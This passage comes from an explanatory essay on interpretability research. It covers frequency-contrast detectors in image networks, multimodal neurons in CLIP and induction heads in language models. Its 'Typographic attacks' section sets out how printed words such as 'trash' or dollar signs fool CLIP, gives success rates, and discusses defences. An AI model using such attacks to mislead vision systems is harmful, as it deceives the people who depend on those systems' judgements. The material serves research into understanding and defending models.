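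For the third test, Schubert generated images with a fine pattern in one half and a coarse pattern in the other. He varied the images' orientation and the ratio between the two frequencies, and plotted tuning curves as the team had done for the curve neurons. Each neuron responded only within a limited range of orientations. Together the family covered all 360 degrees, which is necessary because turning an image by 180 degrees swaps the fine and coarse sides, and a different neuron then responds.

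These stimuli all contained the kind of contrast that the team already thought the neurons detected. The tuning curves therefore show which frequency changes activate each neuron most, but they are weak evidence that nothing else activates it.

### Where the orientation comes from

Schubert and colleagues considered two ways the network could build a neuron that responds to a frequency change in a particular direction. The layer below might already contain cruder detectors of such changes, each with its own orientation, and layer 3a might only refine them. Curve neurons in 3b work this way, drawing on earlier curve neurons with the same orientation. Alternatively, the layer below might contain only neurons that respond to fine or smooth texture regardless of direction. The orientation would then come from the arrangement of the weights, with fine texture exciting the detector on one side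 and smooth texture exciting it on the other.

If the first hypothesis is right, detectors with different orientations should depend mainly on different input neurons. If the second is right, they should all depend on the same input neurons, and only the spatial pattern of the weights should differ.

The team first looked at the weights into one detector, 3a:110. At a glance, most of its input neurons fell into two clusters. One cluster excited the detector on the left and inhibited it on the right, and the other did the reverse. The team was surprised to find the same two clusters feeding each of the other detectors. One cluster seemed to respond to fine textures in general and the other to smooth ones, as the second hypothesis predicts.

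To check the clusters, the team used non-negative matrix factorization, which summarizes a large table of numbers with a few simple patterns. Here the table W has a row for each position in a detector's grid of weights and a column for each input neuron. With two patterns, or factors, the approximation is

W(p, j) ≈ s₁(p) · c₁(j) + s₂(p) · c₂(j)

where c₁(j) and c₂(j) are the strengths of input neuron j in the two factors, and s₁(p) and s₂(p) are the effects of those factors at position p. The team required the strengths to be zero or more but allowed the effects to have either sign, so that a factor could excite a detector in one place and inhibit it in another.

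Suppose a detector has only three positions and four input neurons, with these weights:

| Input neuron | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (fine texture) | 4 | 0 | −4 |
| B (fine texture) | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| C (smooth texture) | −3 | 0 | 3 |
| D (smooth texture) | −1 | 0 | 1 |

The first factor has strengths of 4, 2, 0 and 0 for the four neurons and effects of 1, 0 and −1 at the three positions. The second has strengths of 0, 0, 3 and 1 and effects of −1, 0 and 1. For neuron A at the right-hand position, the formula gives −1 × 4 + 1 × 0 = −4, and it reproduces the other eleven weights.

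The example also shows that the split into two factors comes partly from the method. If strengths could be negative, a single factor would reproduce the whole table, with strengths of 4, 2, −3 and −1 and effects of 1, 0 and −1. The method needs two factors because it doesn't allow negative strengths. Finding two factors with opposite arrangements therefore adds little to what the team had already seen in the weights. The factorization was more useful for turning each cluster into a single combination of neurons that the team could test.

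Feature visualizations of the two combinations showed a generic fine texture and a generic smooth one. Voss then measured how each combination responded to images of single-frequency waves, which she rotated and varied from one to ten repetitions across the image. One combination responded to high frequencies and the other to low frequencies, and both mostly ignored orientation. This result is the strongest evidence for the second hypothesis, because the combinations could instead have detected particular patterns or directions.

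The spatial weights also remove any doubt that what appears in the smooth half of the visualizations affects the detector. On that side, the low-frequency factor excites the detector and the high-frequency factor inhibits it. The high-frequency factor also responds slightly to bright greens and magentas, which may explain why the fine-textured side of the visualizations contains only those colours.

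One input neuron detects contrasts in texture. Its weights to the detector 3a:70 roughly followed the pattern for high-frequency inputs, perhaps with a slight positive bias. The neuron had looked like an exception because it already has a spatial structure and could have passed an orientation on to 3a:70, in which case its weights should have formed a solid positive stripe down the middle.

InceptionV1's design may have made the factors look unusually clean. As with the curve neurons, the input passes through a small intermediate layer, which compresses the weights much as the factorization does. The team found similar factors in networks without this bottleneck, so the design can't be the whole explanation.

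Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, treat this circuit as an example of probably the simplest way to build a family of rotated detectors, in which the inputs stay the same and one pattern of weights rotates from detector to detector. They found the same arrangement with inputs and outputs swapped elsewhere in InceptionV1, where neurons that detect green-purple contrasts at various angles feed neurons that respond to one of these colours surrounded by the other.

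### Boundaries in the next layer

To learn how the network uses the detectors, Schubert and colleagues ranked the neurons of layer 3b by the overall size of their weights from the whole family (the square root of the sum of the squared weights). Eight of the top twenty help detect boundaries. Others in the layer respond to bumps, line-like and curve-like shapes, or textures. The figure would be easier to interpret if they had also given the share of boundary detectors in the whole layer.

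The details of the weights are more convincing than the count. Neuron 3b:345, which detects vertical boundaries, gets strong excitation from detectors of frequency changes across a vertical line, whichever side has the fine texture. This makes sense because an object can be on either side of its edge. The neuron also gets input from detectors of ordinary edges, colour contrasts and the ends of lines, so a change in frequency is one of several cues. In other neurons, high-low frequency detectors have strong negative weights at some angles. These weights seem to indicate where an object should continue without a break.

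Schubert and colleagues report no ablation, so they don't show how much the network's classifications depend on these fifteen neurons. The circuit suggests that without these neurons, the boundary detector 3b:345 would respond less to boundaries marked only by a change in texture. Overall accuracy might hardly change, because most objects also differ from their backgrounds in colour or brightness. We can't tell from the weights alone how large either effect would be.

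### Other networks

The team found similar individual neurons in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50, three image networks with quite different designs. In these networks and InceptionV1, the detectors are 29 to 33 percent of the way through the layers. The factorization also gave one high-frequency and one low-frequency factor in AlexNet and in versions of InceptionV3 and ResNetV2-50. This partly provides the evidence Olah and colleagues had asked for in *Zoom In*, that several networks share the same weight structure as well as similar-looking neurons.

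Training on similar photographs could explain much of the agreement. Cameras often blur the background, which makes a change in frequency a useful sign of an object's edge. Schubert and colleagues also found three candidate detectors in a version of AlexNet trained on photographs of places, but this doesn't rule out the explanation because the training images were still photographs. They accept that the detectors might not form in a network trained on artificial images.

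*Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data* (2023) provides separate evidence about the depth at which networks represent high-low frequency contrasts. Probes trained to recognize these contrasts were most accurate in the intermediate layers and comparatively poor in the earliest and latest ones, whereas accuracy for snakes kept rising with depth. This is consistent with high-low frequency contrast being an intermediate feature that later layers turn into something else.

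### A resemblance in the mouse

In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues reported that some neuroscientists thought high-low frequency detectors might be a feature that people discover in artificial networks before finding it in brains. Six years later, *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* (Ding, Tran and colleagues, 2026) described something similar in mice.

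They showed 5,100 photographs to awake mice while recording thousands of cells in the primary visual cortex, the first area of the cortex to process what the eyes see. Overnight they trained a convolutional network to predict each cell's response to any image. They used this model to create 20 images for each cell that differed from one another as much as possible, but were each predicted to produce at least 85 percent of the response to the cell's single best image. The next day they showed these images to the same mice. The cells responded about 75 percent as strongly as they did to their best image, reasonably close to the prediction.

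For many cells, one part of the varied images could contain any crop from a certain texture, while the other part had to contain a fixed pattern. In 76.5 percent of cells, the preferred images had higher spatial frequencies in the textured part than in the fixed one. The researchers also took photographs of birds and replaced each bird and its background with stripes. The preferred striped images of 99.1 percent of the cells contained a boundary. The two sides differed only in frequency for 39.2 percent of cells, and in both frequency and orientation for another 38.3 percent. The striped-image results come from the model, since the mice never saw these images.

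The match with InceptionV1 is only partial. The network's factors respond to fine or smooth texture in general, whereas the mouse cells are more selective. When Ding and colleagues replaced the fixed pattern with random pieces of photographs, the cells' responses fell to 55 percent. The study also does not show that the mouse cells combine one high-frequency and one low-frequency input, as the network's detectors do.

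The mouse finding was most likely independent of the network finding. The researchers' method did not involve looking for any particular feature, and the abstracts of their early reports do not mention the network's detectors. Ding's (2022) conference abstract, *Inception loops reveal novel spatially-localized phase invariance in mouse primary visual cortex*, describes cells that tolerate shifts of a pattern within part of their field of view, but does not mention differences in frequency. The abstract of the first full preprint, *Bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex* (Ding, Tran and colleagues, 2023), includes those differences but not the comparison to networks. The abstract of the revised preprint (Ding, Tran and colleagues, 2025) mentions that similar patterns excite some units in artificial networks, and the discussion notes a "striking resemblance" to the detectors described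 by Schubert's team.

The projects are linked in two ways. Sophia Sanborn, whom Olah and colleagues thank in *Zoom In* for discussing connections with neuroscience, co-wrote the 2025 and 2026 versions, though not the 2023 one. The method for creating varied images also comes from work on artificial networks. A shared method could produce shared artifacts, but the recordings from live mice and the similar images produced by models with a different architecture make this less likely.

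The mouse team wasn't trying to confirm the suggestion in *Zoom In*, so it had little reason to read the network's feature into its data. That also meant nobody specified in advance how close a match would count as success. The underlying idea was also less new to vision researchers than to the people studying InceptionV1. Ding and colleagues cite 1986 experiments by Klymenko and Weisstein on how people use spatial frequency to tell an object from its background. People often see the region with the finer pattern as the object.

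## Multimodal neurons in CLIP

Curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors are in early layers. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) studied the last layers of CLIP, an image model. They found neurons that seem to respond to subjects such as Spider-Man, Donald Trump or parts of Africa. Nobody can draw Spider-Man in every possible form the way one can draw an arc at every angle, and too many layers separate these neurons from the pixels to trace the weights by hand. The researchers therefore had to rely mostly on photographs and on their own judgement of what the photographs had in common.

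CLIP, which OpenAI announced in January 2021, consists of two networks. One turns an image into a vector, and the other turns a piece of text into a vector of the same length. OpenAI trained them together on images from the internet and their captions. At each step the networks process a batch of pairs, and the training procedure adjusts the weights so that each image's vector moves closer to that of its own caption and away from those of the other captions. The measure of closeness is cosine similarity,

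sim(I, t) = u · v / (|u| |v|)

where u is the vector for the image I and v is the vector for the text t.

Anyone can then use CLIP to sort images into their own categories by writing a caption for each category, such as "a photo of a dog", and choosing the caption whose vector is most similar to the image's. If the similarities for dog, cat and goose are 0.21, 0.27 and 0.18, the answer is cat. The more conventional method is to train a probe on the image network's activations.

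Captions often repeat words visible in the picture, such as the name on a shop sign. Recognizing written words therefore helps a network match images with captions, even if nobody intended to teach it to read.

### A spider, a costume and a word

The article's list of contributions credits Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, with first observing that the model was learning to read. Michael Petrov built the software that collected dataset examples for CLIP's neurons, and he and Gabriel Goh found the Spider-Man neuron while viewing those examples.

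Neuron 244 in the next-to-last layer of RN50-x4, a mid-sized version of CLIP whose image side is a convolutional network, responds to Spider-Man. It responds to photographs of people in the costume, comics and drawings of the character, real spiders, and an image of the word "spider". Goh and colleagues contrast it with a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to photographs of faces but hardly at all to drawn faces or text. They call a neuron multimodal if it responds to the same subject in photographs, drawings and writing. Cammarata connected these neurons with cells that neuroscientists had described in the human brain in 2005, one of which responded to photographs of the actor Halle Berry, sketches of her and her written name.

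The neuron might respond to this mixture of costumes, comics and lettering only because of a colour or pattern in the costume. Posters often show a character together with his name, so the lettering could be there by accident. The team tested this by turning English words, such as "spider", into images with no costume or other content, and recording which words excited each neuron most.

It is more accurate to describe the Spider-Man neuron as responding to Spider-Man and things associated with him than as polysemantic. It also responds to other heroes and to villains from the films and comics, and spelling can't explain most of those responses. Spelling could explain why the neuron responds to both spiders and Spider-Man, which share a name but don't look alike. CLIP does contain neurons whose triggers seem to share little more than some spelling. One responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines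 and the name Philip, and another to actors and velociraptors. Goh and colleagues call these conjoined neurons, though they haven't ruled out coincidence.

Spelling does matter elsewhere in the layer. The team represented each written word by the activations it produced, minus the average over 10,000 words. The nearest neighbours of "France" included "French" and "Paris", but also "Francis" and "Pairs".

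Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau (2022), in *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP*, found evidence of both abilities in a different version of the model. When they gave CLIP images of random letter strings, it picked the matching typed string from 20,000 options 62 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent for real words. CLIP had most likely never seen these strings, so it must recognize letters to some extent and not just whole familiar words. When they replaced the typed class names of ImageNet with images of those names, CLIP still matched 11 percent of photographs to the correct class out of 1,000, about a hundred times better than chance. It therefore also connects written words with what they mean.

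### Fifty neurons

Goh and colleagues checked a sample of 50 neurons from the last convolutional layer. They judged 76 percent interpretable and 18 percent polysemantic but made up of parts they could understand. They could not interpret the remaining 6 percent. Because the sample is so small, the true share of interpretable neurons could easily be anywhere from 64 to 88 percent.

The lack of a measured comparison with random directions is a bigger problem than the sample size. Bolukbasi's annotators found patterns in random directions of BERT about as often as in its neurons. Goh and colleagues write that single neurons in CLIP seemed easier to interpret than random directions, but they describe this as a qualitative impression and give no figure. The 76 percent result shows that people can describe most of these neurons, but not that the neurons are better units than other directions in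 the same layer.

A sparse linear classifier gives further evidence that individual neurons carry information about specific subjects. The team trained it on ImageNet, using only three neurons per class on average, and its top five guesses included the right class for 56.4 percent of images. That is poor by modern standards, but so few neurons would be unlikely to achieve it if the layer spread every subject evenly over thousands of them.

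### Below the strongest responses

To study the Trump neuron, the team collected about 650 images from across its full range of activation and labelled them blind, as Cammarata had done for curves. Among images that excited the neuron by more than 30 standard deviations, over 90 percent were related to Trump, including caricatures, effigies and hats with his slogan. People who had worked closely with him, such as Mike Pence and Steve Bannon, produced weaker responses. The full range suggests that the neuron detects a political subject centred on Trump, although the top nine images alone would have suggested a detector for one man.

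This kind of labelling shows how many of the strongly activating images involve Trump, but not how reliably a picture of Trump activates the neuron. To test that, the team searched the web for photographs of various public figures giving a speech at a microphone and measured the neuron's response to each person.

The negative end of the range unexpectedly included four images related to black and gay rights, which seemed to inhibit the neuron strongly. To test this pattern on new images, the team searched for "black rights" and "gay rights" and took the first ten images for each without checking their activations. The test was small, but these images reliably produced values about three to six standard deviations below zero.

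The Africa neuron shows more clearly how top examples can mislead. The team labelled more than 400 images for it, again without seeing the activations. Its strongest responses were to flags, country names, maps and other national symbols. Its medium responses, which are much more common, were mostly to people of African descent. Someone who saw only the top images would conclude that the neuron identifies countries by their symbols. They would miss that it responds to ethnicity in most of the photographs that activate it, which matters a great deal when checking the model for bias.

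Goh and colleagues suggest that the difference arises because any picture of a person gives some weak evidence about the region, while a flag is rare but gives strong evidence. They had to run millions of images through the network to fill the most extreme bands of activation, so a display of the top nine images shows what the neuron does in very unusual cases.

The viewers' knowledge also limited what they could see. The article calls this the East Africa neuron, although the word that excites it most is "Ghana", a country in West Africa. RN50-x4 has two other Africa neurons, and the team suspected interesting differences between the three but lacked the cultural knowledge to recognize them. They did learn something from the feature visualization of a South African neuron, which contained the word "Imbewu". They found that this was the title of a South African television drama.

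### The city without a neuron

When members of the OpenAI team ran their own photographs through CLIP, it often recognized San Francisco, and sometimes even the neighbourhood. Yet OpenAI's announcement reports that the team could not find a San Francisco neuron despite their best efforts. They also used attribution to check whether CLIP represented the city as a combination of neurons for simpler ideas such as "California" and "city", but it didn't separate neatly into such parts. They suspected that the information was encoded as a direction in the model's activations or as some more complicated structure.

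Like San Francisco, the vast majority of people CLIP recognizes have no neuron of their own, according to Goh and colleagues. Viewing neurons one at a time can reveal that a neuron for some subject exists, but failing to find one is weak evidence that the network can't recognize that subject. This method missed Gorton's curve detectors for the same reason.

For some subjects the team could work out the combination. Ignoring position in the image, the score for an image and a text is roughly

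score = xᵀ W y / (|x| |y|)

where x is the vector of image neurons, y is the text vector and W is a fixed matrix. Multiplying W by the vector for "I feel jealous" gives a weight for each image neuron. After some cleaning up by hand, jealousy came out as success plus grumpiness, and boredom as relaxation plus grumpiness. For each emotion, the team then artificially raised the activation of the most heavily weighted neuron while the network processed a blank image, and confirmed that the score for the emotion rose. This is a real intervention on single neurons, although an easy one to pass, because so little computation separates them from the output.

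### Typographic attacks

After the team discovered that CLIP was using text to classify images, Radford proposed trying to fool it with writing. If the same neurons respond to a thing and to words for it, writing those words on something else should change CLIP's classification, and it often did. A picture of a meerkat with "iPod" written over it eight times scored 95.5 percent for iPod and 0.2 percent for meerkat. Handwritten labels on household objects also fooled CLIP.

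The team then measured how often such attacks succeed on 1,000 images from ImageNet's validation set. They printed the text on every image in the same font at the same eight positions, which they had chosen arbitrarily. An attack succeeded if its target became the top answer for an image that CLIP hadn't already put in that class. Without any added text, CLIP classified 74.2 percent of the images correctly. These are the results for four of the attacks, using a probe as the classifier:

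| Target class | Added text | Pixels changed | Success rate | How the team found the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waste container | trash | 7.6% | 95.4% | Viewing neurons |
| Great white shark | shark | 8.3% | 62.2% | Searching class names |
| Siamese cat | meow | 8.4% | 46.5% | Viewing neurons |
| Piggy bank | three dollar signs | 7.0% | 36.4% | Viewing neurons |

The team found attack texts in two ways. They looked for neurons that seemed sensitive to particular words, which led to the waste container, Siamese cat and piggy bank attacks. They also ran a brute-force search through ImageNet's class names for short names that worked as attacks, which found "rifle", "pizza", "radio", "iPod", "shark" and "library".

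Viewing neurons led to attack texts outside the list of class names. The neuron that responds to piggy banks, for example, also responds to "price", "cheap" and the dollar sign, which a search through class names would not have found. The attacks found by viewing neurons were not reliably stronger, since "shark" beat two of the three texts. Viewing neurons also narrowed the search and gave a reason to expect each attack to work. However, a search through a whole dictionary would probably have found "trash", and someone who knew that CLIP connects written words with their meanings might have found it too.

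The attacks confirm a surprising prediction about CLIP as a whole, that writing can override what an object looks like, but they are weaker evidence about particular neurons. OpenAI explains the piggy-bank attack by saying that the dollar signs activate a "finance neuron", number 1330. Testing this would require ablating that neuron and checking whether the dollar signs still cause the misclassification. The team reports no such experiment, and the text might also affect the answer through many other neurons.

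The weakness has persisted. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), which studies such attacks on household robots, cites results from the SCAM benchmark, in which misleading text lowered the accuracy of 99 vision-language models by 26 percent on average.

### Taking the reading out

If reading and seeing were completely fused in CLIP, nobody could remove one without destroying the other. Materzyńska and colleagues tested this by multiplying CLIP's output vectors by a matrix W. They trained W to preserve the match between photographs and their class names while discarding whatever depends on writing. A penalty on

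‖1 − WWᵀ‖

where 1 is the identity matrix, keeps the rows of W close to perpendicular and of length one, so that W mostly selects directions and doesn't distort them.

On 180 photographs of objects with misleading labels, accuracy rose from 49.4 to 77.2 percent. On ordinary ImageNet photographs it fell from 56.7 to 50.4 percent, so the separation was useful but imperfect. Training W to keep only the information about written words worked best with 64 of the 512 dimensions. That information therefore occupies a fairly small part of CLIP's output, but this doesn't show which components of the network put it there.

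Ablating neurons one by one is an obvious way to find out, but it reveals little. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, studied versions of CLIP whose image side is a vision transformer. Many neurons there encode the same concept, so when one is missing the others make up for it. A neuron's direct contribution to the output is also negligible. They measured its influence through the later attention heads instead:

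φ(I) = Σ pᵢ(I) · aᵢ(I) · r

The sum runs over every later head and every image position i. pᵢ is the neuron's activation at position i, aᵢ is how much the head reads from that position, and r is a vector that depends only on the weights for that neuron and head.

They compared the two methods on all the neurons of one layer at once. When they replaced the activations with averages, the network still classified 52.3 percent of ImageNet images correctly, because later layers partly compensated. When they replaced only the contributions φ with averages, which prevented this compensation, accuracy fell to 29.6 percent. Each neuron mattered for fewer than 2 percent of images. Its effect was close to a single direction, which they could describe with a short list of words. The lists often mixed unrelated things, as with one neuron that pushed the output towards both "yacht" and "cabriolet".

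Gandelsman and colleagues also used these descriptions to predict mistakes. To make CLIP classify a dog as a deer, they picked things that the relevant neurons spuriously linked to deer and had an image generator add them to pictures of dogs. CLIP misclassified about 23 of 100 pictures. The figure was 0.3 with randomly chosen neurons and 3.3 with words whose CLIP text embeddings were closest to the difference between the classes. For four other pairs of classes, the method worked only 5 to 8 times in 100, but it beat both comparisons each time. The typographic attacks had no such controls, so this is better evidence that reading individual neurons helps predict mistakes.

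Sparse autoencoders offer directions to study instead of neurons. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) scores how specifically a unit responds to a single kind of thing. In one CLIP model, the original neurons averaged about 0.48. The autoencoders' directions averaged higher in every layer tested, but only slightly (0.50 to 0.54) before the last layer, where they averaged about 0.6.

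### The heads that carry the text

A vision transformer has one extra position, called the class token, that doesn't correspond to any patch of the image. Attention heads collect information there, and its final vector becomes CLIP's vector for the image. In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) trained probes on this token at every layer, using photographs with a wrong class name printed on them. Information about the object built up gradually through the network, while information about the printed word was scarce in the early layers and rose abruptly in the second half.

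To find the heads responsible, they printed text along the bottom of 10,000 photographs and measured where each head's attention went. If the class token gives 0.4 of its attention to itself, 0.45 to patches with text and 0.15 to the other patches, the head's score for that image is 0.45 / 0.6, or 0.75. A few heads, all in the second half of the network, scored far above the rest.

The scores alone couldn't show that these heads cause the problem, so Hufe and colleagues switched heads off in order of score. They kept a head off only if this helped against misleading text, and stopped before accuracy on ordinary images dropped by one percentage point. They never needed to switch off more than about a tenth of the heads. On Materzyńska's photographs, accuracy rose by between 9 and 31 points, depending on the model. They also varied the heads' attention in steps and found that the more these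 heads attended to the class token instead of the image, the less effect the misleading text had.

The researchers used visual inspection again in one check. The highest-scoring head in the smallest model attended to the image more when text was present, as expected, but some ordinary photographs also produced high values. The researchers looked at those photographs and found that the head had detected watermarks and copyright tags that nobody had added for the experiment.

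Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, took account of what a head moves as well as where it reads. For some direction in a head's space, let Vⱼ be how strongly the value vector of patch j points that way, and Aⱼ the attention on that patch. The head's output in that direction is F = Σ AⱼVⱼ. If sⱼ is the patch's score before the softmax, then

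∂F/∂sⱼ = Aⱼ (Vⱼ − F)

With attention weights of 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24 and values of 1, 5 and 2, F is 3.92. The three results are about −0.26, 0.72 and −0.46, so the output would increase only with more attention to the second patch. A head counts as a reading head if its positive results are mainly for patches that contain text.

Although the team chose the directions at random, switching off the heads they found raised average accuracy across five CLIP models from about 55 to 71.7 percent on RTA-100, a set of photographs with misleading labels. In one model, switching off just four heads raised accuracy from 53.4 to 66.5 percent.

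In November the same group published a version with trained directions, *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026). They fitted a separate sparse dictionary to each head and argued that the head is the key unit for separating reading from seeing. The comparable accuracy was 70.8 percent, no better than with random directions. The reading heads can evidently be found without knowing what any direction inside them means, which supports the choice of the head as the unit but not the need for a dictionary. The dictionaries do let people see what the heads respond to. In reading heads, the images that activate a direction have little in common except their text.

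These defences work less well in larger systems that connect a vision transformer to a language model. Hufe and colleagues warned that such systems also use the image patches, which still contain the text. Liu and colleagues removed reading heads from three families of these systems and tested them with questions about images containing misleading text. Accuracy rose by 1 to 2 points for Qwen3-VL and Gemma 3, and hardly at all for InternVL3.5.

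Studying single neurons helped reveal that CLIP connects pictures of a subject with words for it, but it explains poorly how text in an image changes CLIP's answers. Many subjects have no neuron of their own, many neurons respond to several subjects, and ablating one neuron usually changes little. A small group of attention heads explains much more of the effect of misleading text, and the evidence for their role includes interventions that the original study lacked. However, the work on heads used vision transformers, while the Spider-Man and finance neurons are in a convolutional network that has attention only at its final step. That work therefore can't establish whether the finance neuron caused the network to misclassify dogs as piggy banks.

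## Induction heads in transformer language models

An induction head is an attention head that helps a language model continue a pattern from earlier in the same text. If token B followed token A before, and A appears again, the head raises the probability of B. This allows a model to predict words it has never seen in training. Quanta Magazine (2022) gives the example of a made-up surname, Gigamuru. A model can't have memorized which words go with that name, so if it predicts the name correctly, it must be copying it from earlier in the text.

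Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic described these heads in December 2021. They studied very small transformers with attention layers but no layers of neurons, partly because they had made much faster progress with heads than with neurons. Three months later, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) argued in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that induction heads might account for most of the ability of language models, large or small, to use what they have read so far. The evidence for the circuit is much better than the evidence for this larger role.

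### A stripe at a fixed distance

The behaviour is easiest to see in repeated text. Suppose the input is a start marker followed by six tokens: plum, rope, moth, plum, rope, moth. The table shows where an ideal induction head reads from at each position and which token it makes more likely.

| Position | Token | Where the head reads | Token it makes more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | plum | start marker | none |
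| 2 | rope | start marker | none |
| 3 | moth | start marker | none |
| 4 | plum | position 2 | rope |
| 5 | rope | position 3 | moth |
| 6 | moth | position 4 | plum |

At the first three positions, the current token has not appeared before, so the head attends to the start marker and does nothing. At position 4, the current token is "plum", which also appeared at position 1. The head attends to the position just after that earlier copy, which holds "rope", and raises the probability of "rope". The next two positions work the same way.

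In the attention pattern, rows 4, 5 and 6 have dark squares in columns 2, 3 and 4, which form a stripe two places to the left of the diagonal. If a text repeats every n tokens, the stripe is n − 1 places back. On the podcast AXRP, Neel Nanda, one of the researchers on both papers, gives the example of a passage that recurs 100 tokens later, where every token attends 99 tokens back. The exact distance distinguishes an induction head from a head that attends to earlier copies of the same token, which would produce a stripe 100 places back.

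Ordinary prose seldom repeats long passages, so the stripe breaks into short pieces. Elhage and colleagues showed their induction heads' attention patterns on the first paragraph of a Harry Potter novel and suggested that readers look at the names "Dursley" and "Potters", which the tokenizer splits into several tokens. When a name recurs, the head attends from each of its tokens to the token that followed that one the first time.

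### Did the plots come first?

The published record doesn't show whether someone discovered induction heads by noticing their distinctive stripe. The contributions list in Elhage and colleagues' paper credits Olah with discovering the heads but doesn't describe how he did it. Nanda told AXRP that he joined Anthropic after the discovery and couldn't speak to its history, but he guessed that the heads stood out because they are so useful to a model and because the stripe is easy to spot.

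The paper itself suggests that a calculation came first. For each pair of heads in different layers, the team measured how strongly the later head reads what the earlier one writes. A head can read another's output through its queries, its keys or its values, and for keys the measure is

‖W_QK · W_OV‖ / (‖W_QK‖ · ‖W_OV‖)

where W_QK is a matrix that determines where the later head reads, W_OV is a matrix that determines what the earlier head writes, and ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. In one two-layer model, a single head in the first layer had unusually strong connections to the keys of several heads in the second. Elhage and colleagues write that they originally looked at these heads for that reason.

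Olah presented the material in a different order in a talk before either paper came out, recorded as Stanford CS25's *Transformer Circuits, Induction Heads, In-Context Learning*. He began with a sudden change in how well models use their context, then discussed the weights, and then showed attention patterns. Speakers arrange their material to be clear, so the talk isn't good evidence of how the discovery happened. The most direct statement on record is still the one about the weights. The attention patterns then made it obvious what the heads were doing.

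The diagram that pointed to these heads was wrong. Because of a bug in the team's matrix multiplication software, it showed a different quantity, which happened to respond very strongly to induction heads and filter out other connections. In the corrected diagram, the connection to the first-layer head is as important as before, but there are others. For instance, two of the induction heads also read from a head that attends to the last several tokens. The team had described a model with only one kind of connection between heads, but it looked that simple partly because of the bug.

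### How two heads find the next token

At position 4 of the example, the induction head has to find a position whose preceding token was "plum". A head in the first layer can't do this because it computes the key for each position from the token at that position, and the key for "rope" contains no information about what came before it. The circuit therefore needs two heads in different layers.

The first is a previous-token head. At every position it attends to the token just before and adds a transformed copy of it to the residual stream. Write tᵢ for the token at position i, E for the matrix that turns tokens into vectors, and P for the matrix that determines what the previous-token head writes. Leaving out everything else in the layer, the residual stream at position i is now

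xᵢ = E·tᵢ + P·E·tᵢ₋₁

Position 2 now holds a vector for "rope" plus another vector that records that the token before it was "plum".

The induction head, in a later layer, scores each position j from the current position i by

score(i, j) = xᵢᵀ · W_QK · xⱼ

Researchers usually describe this step as a comparison of a query with a key, but the two matrices that produce queries and keys only ever appear multiplied together, as W_QK. Multiplying out the score gives four terms, of which the important one is

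(E·tᵢ)ᵀ · W_QK · P · E·tⱼ₋₁

This compares the current token with the token *before* position j. If the matrix in the middle gives high scores to matching tokens, the head attends to the token that followed the earlier copy. Elhage and colleagues call this arrangement K-composition, because the later head uses the earlier head's output in its keys.

Suppose that at position 4 the start marker scores 3, position 2 scores 7 and the other three positions score 0. The softmax then gives position 2 a weight of 0.98. At position 3, where nothing matches, the start marker still scores 3 and the other three positions score 0, so the start marker gets a weight of 0.87.

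The head now has to turn "rope" at position 2 into a prediction. If Aᵢⱼ is the attention weight, its effect on the scores of all possible next tokens is roughly

Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ · U · W_OV · E·tⱼ

where W_OV now belongs to the induction head, and U is the matrix that turns the residual stream into a score for each token in the vocabulary. For the head to copy, the product U·W_OV·E has to raise the score of the same token that went in.

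One-layer models use a cruder method, in which heads raise the probability of tokens that have already appeared, wherever the current token makes them plausible. These models store the rule for where to attend separately from the rule for what to predict, which causes odd mistakes. If one head makes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely, it must also make "keep … in bay" more likely.

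### What an attention pattern leaves out

Row 4 of the attention pattern shows that the induction head reads from "rope". The word "rope" itself has almost nothing to do with this, since the match depends on "plum" at position 1, which the head doesn't attend to. A viewer who sees only the pattern might wrongly conclude that something about "rope" attracts the head. The previous-token head's pattern is a line one place off the diagonal. This head appears simply to read the neighbouring word, and nothing in the picture connects it to the induction head. Elhage and colleagues write that anyone who overlooked the connection would completely misunderstand what the previous-token head is for.

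Some methods look for important inputs by calculating how much a small change in each would alter the output. Elhage and colleagues point out that these methods can miss "plum" too. When an attention weight is 0.98, its rate of change with respect to its own score is 0.98 × 0.02, or about 0.02. A small change to the key therefore has hardly any effect, even though the whole prediction depends on the key's contents.

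Two different circuits can also produce the same stripe. Olsson and colleagues found signs of an alternative in GPT-2, an older OpenAI model that adds a vector to each token to encode its position. In this alternative, an earlier head attends to previous copies of the current token and retrieves their positions. The induction head then shifts these positions forward by one and attends to the tokens there. It uses the earlier head's output in its queries instead of its keys. Telling the two circuits apart requires examining the weights or intervening on the earlier head.

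Finally, the attention pattern doesn't show what the head does with the tokens it attends to. The start marker's value vector is close to zero, so its weight of 0.87 has almost no effect. Elhage and colleagues corrected for this by multiplying each weight by the length of the value vector. The scaled pattern shows the size of the vector the head moves from each token, but not its direction. Nanda mentions "anti-induction" heads, which have a similar attention pattern but make the attended token less likely.

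### Random tokens and the weights

Natural text isn't a very demanding test of the induction rule, because a head could do well by attending to any earlier token that commonly follows the current one. Elhage and colleagues therefore drew tokens at random from the vocabulary, repeated the sequence three times and displayed the attention patterns again. The stripes remained, even though random tokens lack the usual statistics of language. This is strong evidence of the second grade, since the team chose the input to rule out the most obvious rival explanation.

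Olsson and colleagues also used the test to define induction heads. A head qualifies if, on repeated random tokens, it attends to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence (prefix matching) and raises that token's probability (copying). The prefix-matching score measures how strong the stripe is, so researchers no longer have to judge it by eye. Tom Lieberum used the same criterion to find likely induction heads in the public GPT-2 and GPT-Neo models.

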